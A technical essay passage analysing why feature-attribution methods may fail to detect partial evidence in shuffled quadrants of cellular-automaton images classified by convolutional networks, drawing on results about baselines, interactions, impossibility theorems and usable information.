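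If the filters are already there, using the shuffled quadrants adds almost nothing to C in the compression formula. Ignoring them may even take a more complicated model, because the network would have to restrict its detector to one quadrant. That is harder still in the random layout, where the intact quadrant moves from image to image.

The best reply to the weight-sharing objection is that later layers may discount the early layers' response before it reaches the output. Suppose the experimenters shuffle the 25 rows of a rule 90 quadrant. On average, about one of the 24 pairs of adjacent rows will still be in its original order. All the cells in such a pair agree with the rule, while cells elsewhere agree about half the time. About 52% of the 552 cells in the quadrant that can be tested against the rule will therefore agree with it, compared with 100% in the intact quadrant and 50% in a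 negative image. The difference between the shuffled quadrant and a negative image is no larger than the random variation among negative images, which is also about two percentage points.

GoogleNet and ResNet18 average responses over all positions before their last layer. If they simply averaged these checks, the quadrant with shuffled rows would add about 1/25 as much to the class score as the intact quadrant. If the final layers could learn a separate weight for each quadrant, as they might in the fixed layout, its relative contribution under the linear model above would be the square of that fraction, about 1/625. A detector that needed three successive rows would find them in fewer than one image in 25.

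VGG19 could lose the weak response in its last pooling layers, where a block can cover parts of more than one quadrant. If the same detector responds in two quadrants within a block, the layer keeps only the larger response.

The reply works well for rule 90, but not for every elementary rule. Under rule 4, a cell becomes 1 only if the cell above it is 1 and both of that cell's neighbours are 0. Every row from the second down is then identical, so reordering the rows changes almost nothing, and the detector responds nearly as strongly in the shuffled quadrant as in the intact one. To ignore the shuffled quadrant, a network would have to tell apart two regions that look almost the same, which would hardly improve its classification.

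## The case that attribution methods miss what the network uses

Reordering the rows preserves Rule 4's pattern, so if an attribution map gives the shuffled quadrant no more weight than noise, the map is probably wrong. Lei and colleagues mention this explanation in half a sentence, saying that the methods may not be "sensitive enough to the differences in importance". They don't discuss what would make a method insensitive, but there are several possible causes, which affect different methods.

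### Gradients in a noisy region

Let f(x) be the network's score for the automaton class on image x. The saliency of pixel i is then |∂f/∂xᵢ|. A pixel can have high saliency without carrying evidence about the class, because the network applies the same filters to noise as to everything else.

For Rule 90, the effect of changing one cell can be calculated exactly. Suppose a network checks every cell in all four quadrants against the rule, and its score is the number of checks that agree. Each cell away from the edges takes part in three checks, once as the new cell and twice as a neighbour in the row above. Changing the cell reverses all three results. In the intact quadrant, all three checks agreed, so the score falls by 3. In a quadrant with all its pixels shuffled, each check agreed only half the time, so gains and losses partly cancel and the average size of the change is 1.5. In a quadrant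 with shuffled rows, the few pairs of adjacent rows still in order raise this average slightly.

| Quadrant | Average size of the change | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.00 | 39.9% |
| Shuffled rows | 1.52 | 20.2% |
| Shuffled columns | 1.50 | 19.9% |
| All pixels shuffled | 1.50 | 19.9% |

This network uses the partial information, since the surviving pairs of rows add about eleven agreements to its count. Yet a perfect map of its sensitivity gives only the intact quadrant more than 25%, which is what Lei and colleagues found for their fine-tuned networks in the random layout. Real networks are more complicated than a counter, so the match doesn't prove that the fine-tuned networks worked this way. But it does show that a network can produce that result without ignoring the shuffled rows.

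The output depends on the noise quadrant's cells, so its 20% isn't a mistake either. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a related problem with suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but still help a model. If one input is a signal plus interference and another is the interference alone, a model can subtract the second from the first. The second input then has a large weight, although it can't predict the target by itself. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values all assign importance to such variables. A region without evidence can therefore have a substantial score, and weak evidence elsewhere is noticeable only if it scores higher.

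*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) observed that saliency maps of trained networks are also very noisy. Averaging leaves much of this noise in place because saliency takes absolute values first, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. Suppose the gradient at each pixel has random noise with a standard deviation of σ, and weak evidence adds a constant r·σ to it. For small r, the average absolute value is multiplied by only about 1 + r²/2. Evidence one tenth as large as the noise raises it by 0.5%, which would change a quadrant's share from 25% to about 25.1%.

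### The zero baseline

Input × gradient, and integrated gradients from a black baseline, always give a score of zero to black cells that enter the network as 0s. Under rule 4, for example, about seven in eight cells below the first row are black. A network could recognise the rule largely by its black columns, and neither method would highlight any cell in them.

How much this matters depends on preprocessing. Before an image reaches a network trained on ImageNet, the program usually subtracts the average pixel value and divides the result by the standard deviation. In the red channel, that turns 0 into about −2.1 and 1 into about 2.2. An array of zeros is then a grey image, and no cell is invisible. Lei and colleagues don't mention this step in their methods section.

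A black baseline has a second problem. If x′ is the baseline image, the scores from integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, means that the scores explain the difference between the image and the baseline. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that the baseline should therefore be neutral, meaning that it lies on the boundary where the network favours neither class. For half of the elementary rules, including rule 90, a black image is far from neutral. These rules turn three black cells into another black cell, so an all-black image obeys them everywhere. The counting network would give it a higher score than a test image with three shuffled quadrants, and integrated gradients would then explain why the test image scores lower than the black one.

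Earlier studies reviewed by Morasso and colleagues found that different baselines led to very different maps, and that a baseline of zeros was often among the worst. In one comparison, the average image worked better. Morasso and colleagues' own method searches for points on the decision boundary and picks a suitable one for each input, but they tested it only on small synthetic problems. For the automaton images, shuffled copies of the image itself are a more obvious baseline, since the network's task is to tell shuffled images from originals. One copy wouldn't be enough, because under rule 90 about half of its cells would match the original by chance and get a score of zero. Averaging over many copies would avoid that.

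### Interactions between cells

An automaton's rule relates several cells to each other, while an attribution map has to give each cell its own score. The function

f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

is the exclusive or. It equals 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients averages the gradient over the points (α, α), where α runs from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which is 1 − 2α along this path. It falls steadily from 1 to −1 and averages zero, so x₁ gets a score of 0, and so does x₂ by symmetry. Yet changing either input would turn the output from 0 to 1.

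Shapley values give the same answer. They come from game theory and average what an input adds over all the orders in which the inputs could be introduced. In the notation of Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, the score of input j is

Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ j) − v(J) ],

where d is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set J that leaves out j, and v(J) is the model's output when only the inputs in J are present. In the exclusive or, x₁ raises the output by 1 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second. The average is 0.

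| Method | Score of each input at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 |
| Input × gradient | −1 |
| Occlusion | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0 |
| Best linear fit to all four combinations, as in LIME | 0 |

This kind of disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

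The same calculation applies to a complete rule 90 check. The three cells agree with the rule when an even number of them are 1, so an agreeing check has either no white cells or two. If the detector is the simplest polynomial that equals 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, integrated gradients from a black image gives every cell in an agreeing check a score of 0. Only violations of the rule produce nonzero scores. The intact quadrant has no violations, so it would be blank on the map, even though it holds nearly all the evidence.

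Changing the baseline fixes this. If black is −1, white is 1 and the baseline is a grey image of zeros, the detector for cells a, b and c becomes (1 − abc)/2, which has a neutral value of one half at the baseline. Each cell then gets 1/6 from an agreeing check and −1/6 from a violated one. These scores cancel on average in the noise quadrant, while the quadrant with shuffled rows has an average score about 1/25 as large as the intact quadrant's. Averaging over enough images would therefore reveal the partial information in the shuffled rows.

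But it shows only if the scores keep their signs. Morasso and colleagues say researchers commonly keep only the absolute values. Taking absolute values cell by cell would bring back the shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. Lei and colleagues don't explain how they combined positive and negative scores, so it isn't clear which result to expect from their maps.

Their networks also may not have computed anything like this polynomial, since many other functions have the right values for pure black and white cells. Integrated gradients also depends on the output for the greys in between, which don't appear in training. The method passed Lei and colleagues' test on VGG19 in the fixed layout, so it can't have left the intact quadrant blank there.

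### Redundant evidence

Sometimes a map gives a region no weight because the output already has all the evidence it can use. Let s₁ be the evidence a network finds in the intact quadrant and s₂ the evidence it finds in the quadrant with shuffled rows, and suppose its output is

f = min(1, s₁ + s₂), with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.3.

The sum is 1.3, but the output can't go above 1, so removing s₂ doesn't change the output. The gradients of s₁ and s₂ are both 0, because a small change in either leaves the sum above 1.

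The Shapley value of s₂ is higher, at 0.15, which is the average of the 0.3 it adds to the output if it comes first and the 0 it adds if it comes after s₁. The value for s₁ is 0.85, because it adds 1 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes after s₂. Integrated gradients increases both inputs from zero together and stops adding to their scores when the inputs sum to 1, about 77% of the way along.

| Method | Score of s₁ | Score of s₂ |
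|---|---|---|
| Saliency or input × gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one input | 0.70 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Shapley value | 0.85 | 0.15 |

This network has learned to detect s₂, because if s₁ were absent, s₂ would raise the output from 0 to 0.3. But on this image the output is the same with or without s₂. The first two methods' score of zero for s₂ is therefore correct as a measure of what this output depends on, but misleading as a measure of what the network learned. In their two explanations, Lei and colleagues assume that a network either uses a region or doesn't, and redundant evidence fits neither description well.

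Pooling can act as such a ceiling in a convolutional network, and converting scores to probabilities creates a softer one. If shuffled rows contributed 0.5 to a class's lead of 9.2 over the other class, removing them would cut the lead by 5% but lower the probability only from 99.99% to 99.98%. This softer ceiling matters less for fractional importance because it shrinks every pixel's gradient by the same factor, which cancels when each pixel's importance is divided by the total. Losses from pooling still affect these fractions because they reduce only the weaker response.

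Shapley values aren't a simple remedy, because they depend on how an absent input is defined. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two main definitions. One replaces the missing inputs with reference values. The other averages the output over all images that match the inputs still present. Suppose a network reads only s₁, and that s₁ and s₂ both occur in every automaton image and never in a negative one. The presence of either region then implies the presence of the other, so the second definition gives them equal Shapley values, even though the network ignores s₂.

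Redundancy also makes it harder to compare networks. When features carry overlapping information, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next and complete. A ranking that follows each network must change when the networks differ. An average over many networks can be stable, but it may be wrong for any one of them.

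*Signal or noise?* tested attribution methods on networks that classify heart recordings. Maps from networks trained on the same data with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks were accurate. Some of that variation may be real, because the networks may have learned to use different parts of the recording. Whether or not it is real, such variation would make small differences in share between the quadrants hard to interpret from a single training run.

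### Hiding too little

Occlusion avoids gradients, but the 3 × 1 patch in the quadrant experiment removed very little evidence. About half the cells in a rule 90 image are already black, so blacking out three cells changes only one or two of them and reverses four or five of the 552 checks in a quadrant. If the network's lead rises linearly with the number of agreeing checks, from −9.2 when half agree to 9.2 when all do, placing the patch in the intact quadrant would lower the lead by about 0.3 and the probability of the automaton class from 99.99% to 99.986%.

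In the quadrant with shuffled rows, the effect is smaller still. Agreements barely outnumber violations, so a reversal fixes nearly as many checks as it breaks. The lead falls by about 0.012 on average, 1/25 of the fall in the intact quadrant. Individual strips vary far more. A reversal that breaks three more checks than it fixes lowers the lead by 0.2, and one that fixes three more than it breaks raises it by 0.2.

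A larger occlusion patch might not remove more evidence if it is black, because a black region obeys rule 90. Blacking out the whole intact quadrant would leave every check inside it in agreement, and blacking out a noisy quadrant would raise the number of agreements by nearly 300. Occlusion could then rank the quadrants in the wrong order, and increasing the patch size would make the error worse. Filling the patch with shuffled cells would remove the pattern more effectively.

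LIME changes many parts of the image at once, so it doesn't share the problem of the tiny patch. Its linear model has the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − w₀ − Σ wᵢzᵢ ]² + a penalty on the weights,

where zᵢ is 1 if the altered copy z keeps part i of the image and 0 if not, and π(z) counts copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The weights are the attribution scores. A common penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values, and it sets small weights to exactly zero. A weak but real effect can disappear at that step. Lei and colleagues give settings for occlusion but not for LIME, so it is impossible to tell whether the penalty caused its failure on the quadrants.

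### Maps that copy the image

The methods so far may give a region too little weight. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution can also make the opposite error, which matters because guided backpropagation identified the intact quadrant best. Both methods change the rule for passing a gradient r back through a layer of weights W:

- gradient: Wᵀ M r
- deconvolution: Wᵀ [r]⁺
- guided backpropagation: Wᵀ [M r]⁺

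M sets the gradient to zero at units that the image did not activate, and [ ]⁺ replaces negative values with zero.

Nie and colleagues analysed saliency maps, guided backpropagation and deconvolution in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. With enough filters, the saliency map is random noise, as it should be, but the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image. Each small filter contributes a pattern that resembles the patch it responded to, and once the negative values are removed, these contributions add up instead of cancelling. About a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colour channels are enough for a close copy. Deconvolution gives noise in the simplest network, but it also copies the image once the network has a max-pooling layer.

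Training changes the copy, but the copy still doesn't explain the output. In a trained VGG16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG19, the convolutional filters removed parts of the picture that didn't match them, such as plain background. The map looked nearly the same when Nie and colleagues gave the fully connected layers random weights. When they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", the saliency map changed a great deal, but the other two maps barely changed.

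*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed the problem with a check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The check replaces a network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and compares the maps before and after. If the output changes but the map doesn't, the map can't be explaining the output. Guided backpropagation produced the same map after the last layer of VGG16 was randomized. Deconvolution and several methods that pass relevance scores backwards also failed, while methods that use the true gradient passed. Sixt and colleagues also found that a bug in the 2018 study's code had kept guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random, so the method does respond to the early layers and its weakness is in the later ones.

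In the quadrant experiment, a fine-tuned network learned about automata only in its later, fully connected layers, and guided backpropagation is largely insensitive to those layers. The method's map would therefore depend almost entirely on the image and on filters fitted to photographs. Those filters may respond more strongly to the clear-edged triangles that Rule 90 produces than to noise. The intact quadrant would then get a high score for its texture, whether or not the network used that quadrant.

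Texture alone could even produce the expected ranking, because a milder shuffle leaves more visible structure as well as more evidence. Under rule 204, for example, a quadrant with shuffled rows keeps its stripes and should look as important as the intact one. Lei and colleagues do not describe a simple check for this, which would be to give the fully connected layers random weights and recompute the four shares. If the intact quadrant kept its lead, the lead would not be evidence of what the network had learned.

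This objection has limits. Texture in the guided maps can't account for the whole result, because saliency and input × gradient, which respond to all the layers, came next after guided backpropagation in the same test. Deconvolution has the same flaw as guided backpropagation but scored at chance, roughly as a plain copy of the image would, since shuffling a quadrant doesn't change its number of white cells. In the retrained networks, the convolutional filters had also learned from automata, so guided backpropagation could show more of what the networks had learned.

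Researchers also disagree about how to read these maps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that the maps fail the randomisation check but argues that they represent the input information used in a decision, rather than a score for each input. It notes that such maps have helped expose networks' reliance on spurious patterns. On this reading, a bright intact quadrant shows that its content passed through the filters, but not how much that content mattered.

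*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) traces part of the problem to how the final map is made. It treats a backward calculation as a set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels, and an attribution map as the sum of the paths that end at each pixel. Randomising the network's weights layer by layer clearly changed the distribution of paths, even in cases where the maps still looked alike. Adding up the paths can therefore remove information about the network that the backward pass contains. The paper shows this for ordinary gradients and one family of relevance methods, but not for guided backpropagation.

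### What the impossibility theorems cover

Each of these failures involves a particular function, baseline or method. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a broader limit for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. The theorems also assume continuous inputs and a moderately rich class of possible models, such as neural networks. Under these conditions, there is no general guarantee that a user can infer from the scores how a model behaves near an input, and the user may do no better than by guessing at random.

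For a model with one input, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), however f behaves between x′ and x. A function that is still rising at x can have the same score as one that has passed its peak and is falling, so one can't tell from the score whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output. With more inputs, there are more ways to change a model near x and compensate elsewhere so that the scores stay the same. Bilodeau and colleagues also found results close to chance in experiments on images.

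The theorems don't cover saliency, guided backpropagation or deconvolution, which are used in the quadrant experiment, because these methods aren't complete. A plain gradient correctly gives the effect of a very small change to the input, but shuffling a quadrant is a large change. The proof also relies on small changes to continuous inputs, while the automaton images contain only two values. It shows only what can happen for some model in a class, so attribution may work much better on a given trained network than in the worst case.

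Günther and colleagues study that last point. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how a model could behave on other inputs further than the prediction alone does. If the model could be any differentiable function, a gradient is uninformative, because the function may bend sharply just beyond the point where the gradient was measured. The gradient becomes informative if the function's steepness and curvature are limited. Günther and colleagues prove this for tabular data and leave images to future work, but they note that networks trained to resist small changes tend to have clearer gradients. That pattern fits Santos and colleagues' results on photographs, where several methods became more reliable in such networks.

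*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has a separate impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that score features in groups. A quadrant is a natural group. Lei and colleagues scored individual pixels and added up the scores afterwards, which can't recover an interaction that the pixel scores have lost. Scoring whole quadrants would also make exact Shapley values practical to compute. Four quadrants can be present or absent in only 16 combinations, so one image would need 16 runs of the network for each choice of what replaces the absent quadrants.

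Because of their theorems, Bilodeau and colleagues propose giving up general-purpose scores and defining the question first. To find out whether the output changes when part of the input changes, the user can change that part, run the model repeatedly and measure the result. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough such queries can answer a question that attribution scores can't. For the shuffled rows, this would mean destroying the order that remains in the quadrant and recording how far the class score falls.

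Even then, if the evidence is redundant, the answer depends on how the question is worded. With f = min(1, s₁ + s₂), destroying s₂ has no effect while s₁ is present, but lowers the output from 0.3 to 0 once s₁ is gone. The network would therefore appear to ignore the shuffled rows in a test that always keeps the intact quadrant, although removing that quadrant would show that the network can use them.

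## How much class information a shuffle leaves

Both explanations require that a partly shuffled quadrant still hold some evidence about the class. The amount depends on the rule and on what the network can compute. The figures below for rules 90, 170 and 4 come from direct calculation, not from Lei and colleagues. The calculation is for the case where the first row is random, the shuffle moves whole rows or whole columns, and every image gets a new random order. Lei and colleagues do not say whether they drew a new order for each image.

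### One row of rule 90 is indistinguishable from coin tosses

Under rule 90, each cell is the exclusive or of the two cells diagonally above it. One row of a quadrant is a segment of 25 cells. In every row of the image, all 2²⁵ possible segments are equally likely, so a network that sees only one segment gets no evidence of the rule.

This follows from a general property of surjective automata, in which every possible row has at least one predecessor, a row that turns into it in one step. Every surjective automaton preserves the uniform distribution, in which each cell is an independent fair coin toss (Hellouin de Menibus, Salo and Törmä, 2025, *Symbol Frequencies in Surjective Cellular Automata*). For a surjective elementary rule, every pattern of n cells has exactly four predecessors of n + 2 cells, so if the predecessors are equally likely, the patterns are too. *Probabilistic cellular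 automata and random fields with i.i.d. directions* (2012) credits Hedlund with the converse, that only surjective rules preserve this distribution.

These results are for infinitely long rows, but the images are 50 cells wide and wrap round at the edges. Under rule 90, wrapping adds a small constraint. In every row below the first, the odd-numbered cells contain an even number of 1s, and so do the even-numbered cells. Checking this requires at least 25 cells spread over the whole width, so a segment of 25 neighbouring cells still looks random.

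Only 30 of the 256 elementary rules are surjective. For each of the other 226, some pattern can't occur in any row below the first. Under rule 4, for example, two 1s are never next to each other. Shuffling whole rows preserves this kind of evidence because it doesn't change the order of cells within a row.

### What survives under rule 90

A single row contains no evidence of rule 90, so a network can only detect the rule by comparing rows. In a quadrant with shuffled rows, each of the 24 original pairs of neighbouring rows has a 1 in 25 chance of staying together in the right order. On average, 0.96 pairs survive per quadrant, and about 62% of quadrants keep at least one.

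Some pairs of rows end up adjacent but in reverse order. The rule still relates the two rows, but each cell of the upper row is now the exclusive or of two cells in the lower row. A network would need another filter to detect this. About 87% of quadrants have at least one original pair in either order.

Shuffling columns removes more class information, because checking the rule requires three neighbouring columns. Rule 90 is symmetric between left and right, so three neighbouring columns are still usable if they stay adjacent in either their original or reverse order. The 25 columns contain 23 such triples, and the expected number still usable after a shuffle is 23 × 2/(25 × 24), or about 0.08.

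Rule 90 also relates rows that are further apart. After two, four or eight steps, each cell is the exclusive or of the two cells that many places to its left and right in the starting row. Hellouin de Menibus and colleagues use the same doubling property for a closely related automaton. Two rows that were two, four or eight steps apart can therefore still show a relation if the shuffle puts them together. Including these relations raises the expected number of usable row pairs from 0.96 to 3.4, and of usable column triples from 0.08 to 0.23. However, a filter would have to be 17 cells wide to detect the eight-step relation between two rows, so a network with small filters could combine the necessary cells only in its deeper layers.

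Lei and colleagues expected shuffled rows to be more useful than shuffled columns because the automaton updates a whole row at once. These numbers support their expectation but not their reason. Under rule 90, an intact row is useless by itself, and shuffled rows do better only because a check involves two rows but three columns.

### Other rules lose much less

Under rule 4, the image consists of white vertical stripes one cell wide. Every row below the first is the same, so reordering the rows makes almost no difference. Reordering the columns moves the stripes sideways and may put two of them together, but they remain stripes, even if the rows are reordered too.

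Rule 170 lies between the two. Each cell copies its upper right neighbour, which produces diagonal stripes. Checking a cell against the rule involves two neighbouring rows and two neighbouring columns, so the two kinds of shuffle do equal damage.

The table compares the three rules in a 25-by-25 quadrant. For rules 90 and 170, it gives the expected number of one-step checks whose cells are still in the right arrangement. For rule 4, it gives the share of cells in a lower quadrant that match the cell above.

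| Treatment | Rule 90 | Rule 170 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 576 | 100% |
| Whole rows reordered | 22 | 23 | 100% |
| Whole columns reordered | 1.8 | 23 | 100% |
| Rows, then columns | 0.07 | 0.9 | 100% |
| All pixels shuffled | 0.003 | 0.9 | about 79% |

About 77% of cells in a negative image under rule 4 match the cell above, because most cells are black. A quadrant with both its rows and its columns reordered is therefore as easy to tell from a negative image as an intact quadrant is. In an upper quadrant, the random first row interrupts the stripes but changes only a few per cent of the matches.

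Of these treatments, only a full pixel shuffle destroys the stripes. It still leaves some class information, because it doesn't change the number of white cells. Each stripe adds 25 white cells to a lower quadrant, so a quadrant with five stripes is much brighter than one with two. In a negative image, the white cells are spread over the whole square and the quadrants are about equally bright. A network could use this difference, which doesn't depend on the order of the cells.

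"Partial information" therefore means something different under each rule. For rule 4, a map could reasonably give equal shares to the intact quadrant and the three shuffled ones, but for rule 90, a sensitive map should show a steep drop from the intact quadrant to the shuffled ones. Lei and colleagues average over many rules, which mixes these cases.

### Information that is present and information a network can use

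The table counts only relations between cells that are still close together, but a shuffled quadrant can contain far more information. There are two standard ways to measure that information.

Mutual information measures how much an input X reduces uncertainty about a class Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the input, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally common classes, H(Y) is 1 bit, so an input that always determines the class has 1 bit of mutual information with it.

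This definition sets no limit on the calculation needed to find the class. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the original text, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with any label as the original. Yet the encrypted text is almost useless to a reader or a language model without the key.

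Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a family V of models:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any model in the family V can achieve with the input, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, notes that real model families are limited and can usually extract less.

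A calculation on an input can increase the usable information about the class, but not the input's mutual information with the class. Decrypting a message increases usable information, and so would putting shuffled rows back in order.

Under rule 90, a program could restore the order. It would take every ordered pair of rows in the quadrant, 600 in all, and test whether the second follows from the first. A true pair passes all 23 checks, and in a negative image the chance that any of the 600 pairs does so is about one in 14,000. A quadrant with shuffled rows therefore has a mutual information with the class of almost 1 bit, even though the order is new for each image. How much of this is usable depends on the model:

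| What a model can do with the quadrant | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Count how many of the 552 checks pass | about 0.1 bits |
| Recognise two neighbouring rows that pass all 23 checks | 0.41 bits |
| Recognise such pairs upside down as well | 0.70 bits |
| Compare any two rows, however far apart | almost 1 bit |

A convolutional network is better suited to the first three tasks than to the fourth. In the fourth, the two rows may be anywhere in the quadrant, so the network would need to compare them cell by cell at every possible distance.

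Shuffled columns are a more extreme example. In every column of a lower quadrant under rule 90, the cells in the quadrant's rows 1, 5, 7, 17, 21, 23 and 25 together contain an even number of 1s, because the image is 50 cells wide and wraps round. Shuffling the columns preserves this pattern, since each column stays whole. A random quadrant would have the pattern in all 25 columns about once in 33 million tries, so the evidence is nearly conclusive. But any six of the seven cells look completely random, so a network would get no hint of the pattern until it combined all seven. In Lei and colleagues' fixed layout, the bottom-left quadrant had shuffled columns, so every rule 90 image contained this evidence.

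Lei and colleagues also assumed that the quadrant shuffled both ways "stores no information". For rule 90, that is very nearly true if they shuffled all its pixels. If they permuted its rows and then its columns, as their methods section says, it is false in terms of mutual information. The top row and two side columns of a rule 90 quadrant, 73 cells in all, determine the rest, so there are at most 2⁷³ such quadrants. Each has at most (25!)² arrangements of its rows and columns, giving fewer than 2²⁴¹ grids in total. The quadrant can be filled in 2⁶²⁵ ways, so the chance that a negative image matches one of these grids is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. With enough computing power, one could tell the classes apart almost perfectly. For a network that compares neighbouring cells, the quadrant is still effectively noise, because the shuffle leaves on average only 0.07 of its 552 checks intact.

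Usable information also depends on what else the network sees. *Data Checklist* describes a conditional version, which measures how much an input adds when another is already known. In the quadrant experiment, the intact quadrant alone leaves almost no uncertainty about the class, so the conditional usable information in any other quadrant, given the intact one, is close to zero. This holds even under rule 4, where the other quadrant would be enough by itself to identify the class.

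### Why rearranged data are hard for local networks

Usable information is defined for any family of models, but the definition doesn't specify which data suit a convolutional network. *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues, 2023) derives a condition for networks that combine neighbouring inputs before more distant ones. Such a network can predict accurately if and only if the data have low "entanglement" between each contiguous block of inputs and the rest.

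Entanglement is a term from quantum physics, but here it measures how strongly the inputs inside a block depend statistically on those outside it. The blocks come from dividing a sequence of inputs into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, or an image into smaller and smaller squares. Entanglement is zero if the two parts are independent of each other and of the label. If they are independent once the label is known, it is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

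To calculate it, Alexander and colleagues give the two classes the labels y = 1 and y = −1. They multiply y by one value from each input position and average the result over the data, for every combination of values. They arrange these averages in a table, with a row for each combination inside the block and a column for each combination outside. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits the table into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one pattern over the rows and one over the columns. If ρ_d is the share of the table's total squared size that belongs to pattern d, the entanglement is

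−Σ ρ_d ln ρ_d.

It is low when a few patterns account for nearly everything.

The network in the theorem passes only R numbers from each block to the next layer, where R is the network's width. Later layers get no other information about the block, so if the block and its surroundings are related through many more than R patterns, the network loses some of them.

The theorem has two parts. Let ε measure how far the best possible network falls short of a perfect fit to the table, N be the number of inputs and D the length of the table's shorter side. If the entanglement of any block exceeds

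ln R + 2ε ln D + 2√(2ε),

then the shortfall is greater than ε. If the entanglement of every block is at most

ε² ln R / (8N − 12),

then the shortfall is no greater than ε. There is a wide gap between the two limits. With 2,500 inputs and ε = 0.1, the second is about half a millionth of ln R, so the theorem doesn't decide the many cases in between. Alexander and colleagues show that the gap narrows if all but the R largest patterns are known to be small.

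The theorem also applies to a network with polynomial steps between its layers, unlike VGG19 or GoogleNet, and describes what the network can represent, not what training will find. Still, it helps explain why shuffled rows are difficult. In the original order, a line between the top 12 rows of a rule 90 quadrant and the bottom 13 separates only one of the 24 pairs of successive rows. After a random reordering, it separates about 12.5 of those pairs on average. A network that summarises the top half before comparing it with the bottom half then has to keep much more detail.

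Alexander and colleagues tested the idea on recordings of spoken words, each made up of 4,096 numbers. Networks had to recognise "yes" among other words. The team swapped the numbers at randomly chosen pairs of positions, with up to 4,000 swaps and the same swaps for every recording. Entanglement rose with the number of swaps, while accuracy fell substantially in a convolutional network and two other kinds of local network. The team found the same relationship for three convolutional networks that had to tell greyscale photographs of aeroplanes from other greyscale photographs.

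In a harder version of the speech task, networks had to identify the word. Shuffling every recording into the same random order reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 59.8% to 5.5%. Because the order was the same for every recording, the mutual information between recording and word didn't change, and accuracy fell only because the network could use less of that information.

Alexander and colleagues also tried to undo the shuffling with an algorithm that puts correlated inputs close together. It raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 5.5% to 18%, and from 15% to 65.6% in a version with 50,000 numbers per recording. On a scrambled rule 4 image, the same approach could group the cells of each stripe, because those cells are nearly always equal. It would fail on a quadrant from rule 90, where any two cells are uncorrelated and relations appear only among three or more.

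## What convolutional networks learn from shuffled pictures

Convolutional networks can learn from shuffled images, but how much they learn depends on what the shuffle preserves. A network trained on images with shuffled patches usually learns what remains inside each patch. It learns much less from images with individually shuffled pixels. A network trained only on normal images often fails on shuffled ones, even if the same architecture could have learned to classify them if trained on them.

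A network may be able to learn from shuffled images even if a normally trained network can't recognise them, so a low score from a normally trained network doesn't show that the shuffle destroyed the evidence. Lei and colleagues trained their networks on images with shuffled quadrants, so studies that shuffle the training images are closer to their experiment.

### The same shuffle in training and at test

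Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, tested one network design, VGG-16. They shuffled its feature maps, the grids of numbers that pass from one layer of filters to the next, rather than the images. Before each of the last 30% of the convolutional layers, they randomly reordered the values within every feature map, using new orders at every step. The task was to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 1%.

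| Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 74.10% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 74.07% |
| Shuffled | Normal | 73.74% |
| Normal | Shuffled | 23.49% |

The network trained with the shuffle lost almost no accuracy. The network trained without it lost two thirds of its accuracy when the shuffle was applied at test time, and did slightly worse than a fully connected network with one hidden layer. The task therefore did not require the spatial order in those layers, but normal training had made the network depend on it.

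Networks don't adapt this well to every kind of shuffling. When Fan and colleagues shuffled the order of the feature maps but kept each map's spatial order, a network trained that way reached only 67.56% accuracy, and a normally trained one fell to chance.

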